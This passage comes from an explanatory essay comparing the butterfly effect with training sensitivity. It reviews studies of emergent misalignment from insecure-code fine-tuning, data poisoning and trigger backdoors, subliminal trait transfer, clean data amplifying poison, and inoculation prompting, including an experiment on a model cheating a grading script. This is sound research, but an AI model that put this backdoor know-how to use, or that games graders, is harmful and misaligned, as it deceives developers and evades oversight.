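Training on the control data may also change the model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test of GPT-4o, the original model scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on secure code raised the score to 83.0%, and training on insecure code lowered it to 63.5%. The damage from insecure code is 12 points measured from the original model but 19.5 points measured from the control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier study by Dickson of another common control, insecure code that the user had requested for education. In that study, training on this code made models significantly more misaligned than the originals. The 2026 paper concludes that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor". Differences in answer length can matter too,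 so *An Emergent Mirage* calls for future tests to control for length.

### Insecure code against secure code in twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the best test of whether training on insecure code changes how often misalignment occurs. They fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They repeated both with a second seed, though one model lacks results for that seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

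The table gives the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two fine-tuned models behaved alike. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. "Base" models have had only pre-training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
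|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (<0.001) | +4.42 (<0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (<0.001) | +1.21 (<0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (<0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (<0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (0.287) | +0.18 (0.387) |
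| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 (0.289) | +0.24 (0.376) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (0.274) | +0.28 (0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (0.732) | +0.35 (0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (0.151) | −0.48 (0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 (0.853) | No result |

Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one. Six models never did according to the paper's text, but seven according to its summary table. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed and showed no effect with it.

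For the first five models, all ten differences are positive, so the mean shift and the mean absolute change are both 1.77 points. This is the pattern of the invented case A. For the other seven, the mean shift is −0.04 and the mean absolute change is 0.36. This looks more like case B, though random variation in the answers would produce much the same figures. The split somewhat favors positive differences in the first group, because a model needed at least one large positive result to be in it. But the three models with one significant result could have had a negative difference with their other seed, and none did.

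Each p-value compares two particular models, not the two kinds of training data. A small p-value shows that the model trained on insecure code behaves worse than the one trained on secure code, but two models trained on secure code with different seeds might also differ significantly. Comparing two such models would show how much of each difference to expect from chance in training. DeepSeek-V3.1's differences of 3.06 and 4.42 are probably not due to chance, because they are far larger than the usual variation in the lower half of the table.

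Other experiments support the result for large models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a difference of 2.38 points in GPT-4o, which is not among the 12. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the still larger Qwen3.5-397B. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

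### What two seeds can and cannot show

The figures don't show that the seed determined whether misalignment appeared in the three models with one significant result. A significant result and a non-significant one may be quite close, so one has to test the difference between them directly.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the first difference, 0.99, has a p-value of 0.051, so it is about 1.95 times its standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling answers). The standard error is therefore about 0.51. If it is similar for the second seed, the standard error of the gap between the seeds is √2 × 0.51, or about 0.72. The gap is 2.06 − 0.99 = 1.07, about one and a half standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.14. The same method gives p-values of about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and a little under 0.1 for Qwen3-30B-Base. The evidence that the seeds differ is not convincing for any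 of the three models.

The best evidence that the seed changes the result comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, even though it counts as a model without the effect. Insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. The gap of 0.70 is about 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). Even this evidence is borderline, because we would expect the most extreme of 11 pairs of seeds to show a fairly large gap by chance.

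Some of the negative results are also weak evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same calculation gives a standard error of about one point for each seed, and the second seed's result doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen3-235B.

A larger problem is that researchers can learn very little about a distribution from two runs. Let q be the proportion of all possible runs in which a model becomes misaligned. The probability that neither of two runs produces a misaligned model is (1 − q)², which stays above 5% until q reaches 78%. So after two good runs, a researcher cannot rule out with 95% confidence that three-quarters of runs would go wrong. Similarly, two bad runs are compatible with a q of only 23%. A researcher would need 14 good runs in a row to rule out even a q of 20% or more.

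The finding that 2 of 12 models are consistently misaligned is therefore better read as evidence about average effects than as a count of susceptible models. Twenty or more runs on a mid-sized model such as Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the results form two clusters, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, or vary around a single average.

### Model size and the timing of misalignment

If insecure code shifts the whole distribution, the size of the shift should depend on identifiable features of the model and the training. Some evidence for this is the correlation of 0.67 between model size and the effect of insecure code across the 12 models and GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of this correlation, and that the models differ in family as well as size. Size also doesn't fully explain the effect, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base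 is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 but showed a smaller and less certain effect.

Small models can also become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained all 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, and every one became significantly more misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. They also cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data produced about 42% misalignment in a model with 32 billion parameters. If there is a threshold of about 200 billion parameters, it probably applies to insecure code and not to misalignment in general. However, medical advice is a less demanding test of whether misalignment spreads beyond the training topic, because many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and safety.

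The timing of misalignment during training is another clue about the three uncertain models. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints showed that misalignment appears only once the coding task is mostly learned, and they also show when it appeared in each model. Fine-tuning lasted about 40 updates. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its control was update 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was update 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. For the three models with one significant result, it came later, at updates 28, 32 and 36.

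The models that became misaligned with only one seed are also the ones in which misalignment appeared last. Their other runs might also have become misaligned if training had continued. If so, the three models are examples of case A with a weaker effect, rather than cases where the seed determines which of two outcomes occurs. Training the other runs for longer would test this. However, a weak effect also takes longer to reach statistical significance, so misalignment may appear late in these models partly because of how it was detected.

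In at least one model, the change had begun before the ordinary test could detect it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the last apparently safe checkpoint of Qwen3-235B instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as telling it to be evil. It gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the control's 21–27%. By contrast, when DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint was told to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much nearer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

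The effect also depends on the strength of the training. OpenAI's service did not let Schreiber and Goldstein save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The model still learned almost all of the insecure-code task, but the difference from the control fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. A forced change should weaken when the forcing does, whereas on Lorenz's account a smaller flap would not change how often tornadoes occur. The result fits a forced change, though it is only one comparison.

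## How small a data change can be and still matter

About 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model with 13 billion parameters, even though they make up less than two millionths of its training text. Training data can also pass on a behaviour that no reader would find in it. Most such large effects of small changes repeat from run to run, which we would not expect from sensitive dependence, although they look like butterfly effects.

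### Four measures of size

A change to the training data can be small in at least four ways. It may involve few examples, make up a small share of the data, contain little that a reader would notice, or alter the model's parameters only slightly at each update.

The 250 documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) are tiny by only some of these measures. They contain about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. But a reader would notice any one of them at once, because ordinary text gives way to hundreds of random tokens. Their push on the relevant parameters is probably not small either, because they all train the model to give the same response to the same unusual string, and no other document counteracts this.

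The insecure-code experiment has a different profile. Its 6,000 examples are also few in number, but they made up all of the fine-tuning data.

### A near-constant number of documents

Data poisoning means adding training examples to plant a behaviour in a model. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

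Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination with three random seeds. The backdoor was very narrow, since the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text has visibly broken down.

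With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference.

The number of examples needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes but varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that made a model misuse software tools, which needed several times as many examples. Success again depended on the number of examples rather than their share of the training data. Close to the threshold, whether a run acquired the backdoor depended on the training seed, and the training loss did not indicate whether it had.

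Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a formula they fitted to the results, this number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

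The position of the poisoned examples mattered more. They worked best when scattered throughout fine-tuning. If they all came at the beginning, the clean data that followed weakened the backdoor until it had almost gone after about 100,000 clean examples. If they all came at the end, it took around 100 of them to have much effect. Yet 20 examples could leave a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. Souly and colleagues call this a path dependence. They have no good explanation for it, but suspect that clean fine-tuning puts the parameters in a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

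In a variant where the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned data at the end had little effect because the last updates were too small. In pre-training, by contrast, Souly and colleagues poisoned one model a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end, at the same learning rate, and it learned the backdoor about equally fast each time.

A small amount of data can also undo such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, then trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

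### Why the count can matter more than the share

One might expect clean data to dilute poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, show when it does and when it doesn't. In their model, a learner has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about only one of them. Let φ be the number of quantities divided by the number of examples, and let ε be the share of examples that are poisoned. Each quantity then gets, on average,

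(1 − ε)/φ clean examples and ε/φ poisoned ones.

A simplified version shows why φ matters. Suppose the learner averages the examples for each quantity. The true value is always 0, every poisoned example has the value 1, and 1% of the examples are poisoned. With a million examples per quantity, about 10,000 are poisoned, so every estimate is off by about 0.01 and the average squared error is about 0.0001. With one example per quantity, 99% of the estimates are exactly right and 1% are off by 1, so the average squared error is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

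How fast the error shrinks as the poison becomes rarer also depends on the number of examples. If ε falls to a tenth of its value, the squared error falls to a hundredth when examples are plentiful, but only to a tenth when they are scarce. These rates change in the full theory, which caps the influence of extreme examples at the best level for each amount of poisoning. In one typical case, the damage is proportional to ε when clean examples are plentiful, and to the square root of ε when they are scarce.

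A trigger is an extreme case of scarcity. If it is a made-up string, the clean data contain no examples of it, however many clean documents are added. The poisoned documents are then the only evidence about what should follow the trigger, so their share of the whole dataset doesn't matter. This is an inference from the theory, because Halder and colleagues studied how poison damages a model's general performance and did not measure whether backdoors succeeded. The inference also doesn't explain why the threshold for gibberish lies between 100 and 250 documents.

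### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A change can also be small in that nobody could see anything wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

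The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student were different models. A toy model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, shows why the starting point might matter. Suppose the model's preference for owls is w₁, and the number it writes is w₁ + w₂. The teacher starts with both parameters at 0. Training on owls raises w₁ to 1, so the teacher now writes the number 1.

A student that also starts at (0, 0) writes 0 and has to learn to write 1. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so the student becomes half as fond of owls as the teacher. But a student that starts at (0, 3) writes 3 and has to learn to write 1 instead. Gradient descent lowers both parameters by 1, leaving this student less fond of owls than before.

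The general argument, of which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a one-step version, works in the same way. Suppose teacher and student share their starting parameters, and one update moves the teacher's parameters by Δ, in the direction that most quickly strengthens the trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each number output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's number outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this takes the student towards the trait, multiply the movement by Δ:

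Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the trait or, at worst, stays where it is relative to it. If the student has a different starting point, it has a different J and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so it could move away from the trait.

This covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original theorem is also local, and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same parameters and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on images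 of random noise.

Over 100 seeds, the student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. The cosine similarity between the student's update and the one that would have improved its digit recognition averaged 0.0075, so the two were almost at right angles, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. A component averaging under 1% of the update therefore produced nearly all of the effect, because it usually pointed the same way.

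### The starting point and the data act together

The owl experiment in *Nature* led some researchers to conclude that a shared start is essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, argues that the student can recover the trait from the numbers only if it has the same internal structure as the teacher. More recent experiments show that this is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data separately, using small Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They had to train some of these models themselves because they found that the published PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights had the same starting weights.

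The table gives the proportion of students that became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in the control group, and the median rise in that probability among these students.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
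| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs even when teacher and student share neither starting weights nor pre-training data, but it is far weaker. The medians leave out the students that didn't beat the controls, so they understate the differences. In OLMo, another family of models, using the same model for teacher and student again worked best, but sharing only the starting weights was no better than sharing only the pre-training data. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its finished lists, using the same model gave no consistent advantage.

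The trait doesn't always depend on subtle patterns in the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with randomly drawn numbers, preserving only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. The new lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that one direction in the model's activations accounts for most of the effect. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift and comes to love cats too. Which numbers are linked to that direction differs from model to model, which explains why transfer between models is weak. For instance, when Blank and colleagues steered OLMo towards a trait,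 it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

The effect is also easy to lose. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one setting, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, which identifies the model as Qwen. Without the introduction, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues saw no effect when they trained all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues did, so the effect does not require LoRA.

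These experiments show that a dataset's effect may depend on the model trained on it. The same numbers can give one model a preference for owls and leave another almost unchanged, depending on random choices made before pre-training began. Once the starting model is fixed, the effect is fairly dependable, as the 97% in the table suggests, whereas outcomes can vary between runs that differ only in their seed. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

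### When clean data strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding harmless data can make poisoned data more effective. The name is a joke about homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists and the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

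The extra training that comes with more data can't explain this. When Clarke and colleagues trained the student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many updates as they had used with the full mixture, it still gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones led to German in at most 4% of answers.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. So past a certain point, more poison had less effect. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate again rose and then fell, but it was only 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned.

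The same thing happened in three quite different settings. In the first, Clarke and colleagues used the archaic bird names that had given an earlier model a 19th-century persona, and added clean examples with bird names still in use. In the second, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the third, a small network learned to read a handwritten digit as a 7 if the image had a white patch in the corner. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

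| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | The grading-script instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the behaviour stayed rare in every case. The figures for the persona are probably too high, because the AI model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from a similar experiment that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% clearly were. For the misalignment figures, each training set had 970 examples in total. The mixture that produced 15.7% contained about 194 examples of cheating, and it had more than twice the effect of a set with five times as many.

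The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, general instructions and answers had no effect when they replaced the clean number lists. In the digit experiment, the clean examples were correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, the same digits that carried the patch in the poisoned data. When the same number of images of other digits were added instead, the rate fell from 9.8% to 6.2%.

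### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It has to divide the credit between them. Let t be the part it assigns to the task and m the part it assigns to Michael, and let the full trait have size 1. With n poisoned and k clean examples, the student chooses t and m to minimise

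n(1 − t − m)² + qkt² + at² + cm².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the task and name together should produce the whole trait. The second is the error on the clean examples, where the task appears without the trait. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model, which makes this a ridge regression. A name is only a small part of a prompt, so the student has to change more to make a name matter than to make the task matter, and the penalty c is much larger than a.

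Setting the derivatives to zero gives the part that goes to the name:

m = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qk)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, m is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Nearly all the credit goes to the task, and since ordinary conversation contains no number lists, what the student learned never appears. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises m to 0.76. The clean lists show that the task isn't associated with German, so Michael gets the credit. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), m stays at 0.03.

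The formula also produces the rise and fall at a fixed total. If nearly all the data is clean, c/n is large, and if nearly all of it is poisoned, c/(a + qk) is large. The formula also limits how far clean data can raise m, which can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n), or 0.21 for 400 poisoned examples with these constants. This fits the observed threshold reasonably well. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists but started to answer in German with 500.

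Measurements inside the network also support the explanation. In a student trained on the mixture, the name Michael shifted the activations almost as far as a direct instruction to speak German, and in a similar direction. A student trained on poisoned data alone showed a small shift towards German whether or not the prompt contained the name, as one would expect if training had linked German to the task.

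But the model gets several things wrong. It predicts that poisoned data alone never works, in any amount. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, answered Michael in German every time after training on 200,000 poisoned lists and nothing else. The formula also predicts that more data of both kinds always strengthens the backdoor. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists produced 70% misaligned answers, while 150,000 of each produced only 26%. With the constants above, the formula predicts a rise from 0.75 to 0.98.

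It also doesn't allow for training in batches. When there were only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones eventually weakened the effect. This seems to happen once an average batch contains fewer than about one poisoned example, a threshold that doesn't exist in a regression that fits all the data at once. The training algorithm matters too, since plain stochastic gradient descent produced no German answers in the runs that tested it.

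These findings seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that extra clean data made no difference, but the regression suggests a way to reconcile them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which a harmful request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. The data already showed the contrast between trigger and no trigger, so more clean data added little. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which clean data weakened subliminal learning. The poisoned lists in ordinary subliminal learning have no trigger, so clean lists contradict them. These explanations are inferred from studies that used different models and behaviours.

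### One added sentence

Inoculation prompting changes even less of the data. It adds a sentence to the training prompts, asking for the bad behaviour that the examples show. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe the method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the request, so that it behaves well when the request is absent.

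Clarke and colleagues tried this with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which normally make Qwen3-8B misaligned on many subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning, 54.0% of its answers were misaligned. When the training prompts included the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate fell to 11.3% in tests without that sentence but was 53.4% in tests with it. The model had learned the misaligned behavior about as thoroughly as before, but now showed it mostly when the sentence was present.

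The added sentence's effect depends on its wording and on the training settings. When the training prompts alternated between the sentence and fifteen paraphrases of it, the rate without the sentence was 24.2%, about twice the rate with a single fixed wording. At a higher learning rate, the added sentence made no clear difference.

Prompts that resemble the training prompt can also bring the habit back. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the same sentence about a malicious assistant. The models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but "You are evil" easily made them misaligned, and "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, an instruction that resembled the original but didn't mention cheating raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 10%, compared with 5% in the untrained model.

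Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt works better if it brings out the bad behaviour before training. They attribute this to training having less to change. For example, if the training examples show the behaviour 100% of the time, a model that shows it 5% of the time has 95 percentage points to learn, but if the prompt raises that to 80%, only 20 remain. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them.

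The regression suggests another reason, that the model can associate the bad behavior with the sentence instead of the task. This also creates a danger, because a developer who adds the sentence only to the bad examples and mixes in similar good ones provides the contrast that turns a phrase into a trigger. This happened in the cheating experiment, where adding clean data more than doubled misalignment under the original instruction but left it at about 4% under a normal one. Someone who tested the bad examples without the clean data would have found almost nothing.

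The change is only one sentence long, but it is large by another measure because the sentence appears in all 6,000 examples and so influences every update.

### Nonlinear effects that repeat

In these experiments, an effect may appear abruptly at a threshold, depend on the surrounding data, or weaken as the amount of poison increases. These responses are nonlinear, meaning that they aren't proportional to the change in the data. Lorenz's equations are nonlinear too, and a finite set of equations can't produce chaos without nonlinearity. But many nonlinear systems are not chaotic. For example, water behaves very differently at 99°C and 101°C, but it boils at about the same temperature in every kettle at sea level.

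Thresholds in training are similar, though less exact. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked at every model size. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma nine times on equal numbers of poisoned and clean lists, all nine students answered Michael in German 78% to 98% of the time, and none did so for other names. The size of an effect can vary much more than its direction. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the 100 students' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%, but all of them did better than guessing.

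Close to a threshold, the seed matters much more. Three models trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists answered in German 30%, 0% and 0% of the time. A tiny difference can evidently decide the outcome there, as it can for water at exactly 100 degrees. In a chaotic system, almost any two nearby states separate, but here the sensitive zone is narrow. With 1,500 poisoned lists instead of 500, the average rate of German answers was 78%.

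Removing a single example would be a good way to tell the two apart. With the constants above, removing one of the 5,000 poisoned lists lowers m by less than 0.0001. If the regression is roughly right, two runs that differ by that one list might still end up with different parameters and answer particular questions differently, but German answers would be just as common on average. Comparing twenty runs with 5,000 poisoned lists to twenty with 4,999 would test this.

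## Is there a limit to prediction that better measurement cannot extend?

Weather forecasts probably face a limit that better measurement cannot extend, although researchers still dispute the calculation that first suggested it. Nobody has found such a limit in AI training, and a simple mathematical argument rules out its strictest form for networks whose updates vary smoothly with their parameters. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount a computer can store may alter the finished network about as much as using a new seed does. This resembles such a limit, but ordinary sensitive dependence would have the same effect. The closest thing to a test that could distinguish the two comes from a network with only 83 parameters.

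### Lorenz's 1969 calculation

A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes, and Lorenz wanted to know how long an error in the smallest ones takes to spoil a forecast of the largest. The error grows until it saturates, meaning that the forecast resembles the real flow at that size no better than a randomly chosen flow would. Meanwhile the error has disturbed the eddies twice as large, where it also grows until it saturates, and so on up to the largest. The forecast of the largest weather patterns fails once the error has saturated there, so the forecast lasts for the sum of the times the error spends at each size.

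The time on each rung is roughly the turnover time, which is how long an eddy takes to carry fluid across its own width. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles whenever the size of the eddies halves, and let E(k) be the energy of motion at that wavenumber. As Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues explain in *Atmospheric predictability* (2019), only one combination of k and E(k) has the units of time. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), the turnover time is therefore

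τ ∝ (k³E(k))^(−1/2) ∝ k^(−(3−p)/2).

In three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, so each halving of the eddies' size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Counted in turnover times of the largest eddies, the whole climb takes

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7.

The total never exceeds this, however small the eddies in which the error starts. Eddies a thousandth of the largest size or smaller contribute about 1% of the total, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by observing them. With p = 7/3 the total would be about 4.8. With p = 3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each smaller size adds the same amount of time and the total is infinite.

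The error-doubling times in Lorenz's 1972 talk follow the same trend, from about three days for the broad weather pattern to hours or less for single clouds. Palmer notes that errors in turbulence smaller than clouds double even faster. Palmer's imaginary forecast, which grows from 7 days to 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days, is the same kind of sum with a ratio of 0.5. With a ratio of 0.63, the same first seven days would give a limit of about 19 days.

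### Objections to the calculation

Lorenz's equations describe two-dimensional flow, which naturally has p = 3, but he emphasised results for p = 5/3. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder called this mismatch the primary objection to his model. They largely removed it by rebuilding the model on equations that do produce p = 5/3 and showing that the limit remained. With the two-dimensional equations and p = 3, the forecast had no limit. The distribution of energy seems to matter more than the choice of equations.

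Leung and colleagues dispute the borderline case, p = 3. When they repeated Lorenz's calculation for this case, each halving of the eddies' size still shortened the time an error spends at that scale by about 3%. In a direct simulation of the flow, the reduction was about 15%. Either reduction makes the sum of these times finite. They could not explain why their result differs from Lorenz's. The disagreement affects only wavelengths above about 400 kilometres, where the atmosphere's energy spectrum shifts gradually from the 5/3 law towards p = 3.

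Shen and colleagues object that the 1969 model is linear and numerically ill-conditioned. On that basis, *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2022) warns against treating the model by itself as proof of a universal two-week limit. *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*, by Shen, Pielke, Zeng and their colleagues, also questions the sum of turnover times. The sum assumes that an error spends one turnover time at each eddy size and moves only between eddies that differ in size by a factor of two. It also treats the atmosphere as turbulence that is statistically the same everywhere and in every direction, which is not true of real weather.

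The most damaging objection to the butterfly effect concerns where forecast errors start. In *Atmospheric Predictability*, Durran and Gingrich (2014) drew attention to a neglected experiment in Lorenz's own paper. Lorenz put the tiny initial error into the largest eddies instead of the smallest, and the forecast failed just as soon. Errors spread from large eddies to small ones much faster than from small to large, so an error in the large eddies quickly saturates the small ones and then spreads back to larger scales as if it had started in the small ones.

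Large eddies contain far more energy than small ones, so the same absolute error is a much smaller proportion of their energy. Durran and Gingrich calculated that an error of 0.2% at a scale of 400 kilometres does as much harm as one of 100% at 10 kilometres. If butterflies all over the world flapped together and produced a 100% error at 10 centimetres, an error of a billionth of a percent at 400 kilometres would do as much harm. Removing every initial error at scales below 400 kilometres from their model made almost no difference after the first six hours. The model is very simple, but it reproduced the growth of errors in detailed forecasts of two winter storms surprisingly well.

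The limit still exists despite this objection. But no forecaster can reduce large-scale errors to a billionth of a percent, so those errors are the likely cause of a failed forecast.

Interaction between large and small eddies does not always shorten the range of a forecast. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) studied the equations for two-dimensional flow without friction and found that interactions among many motions can make the large-scale flow more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz described.

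### What such a limit would require of training

For training to have a limit like the one in Lorenz's calculation, four things would have to be true:

1. Differences between two runs come in a range of scales, from fine details to broad behaviour.
2. Differences in finer details grow faster.
3. Differences in finer details cause differences at the next scale up.
4. The times spent on successive scales shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

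The directions in which a network's parameters can move are one candidate for the scales, because the loss curves sharply along some of them and hardly at all along others. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) calculated how tiny changes to a network's starting parameters affect its final ones. Their network had 4,810 parameters and learned to recognise small images of handwritten digits. Training magnified changes along about 500 directions, some by several orders of magnitude. It preserved changes along about 3,000 directions almost exactly and shrank those along about 750 others.

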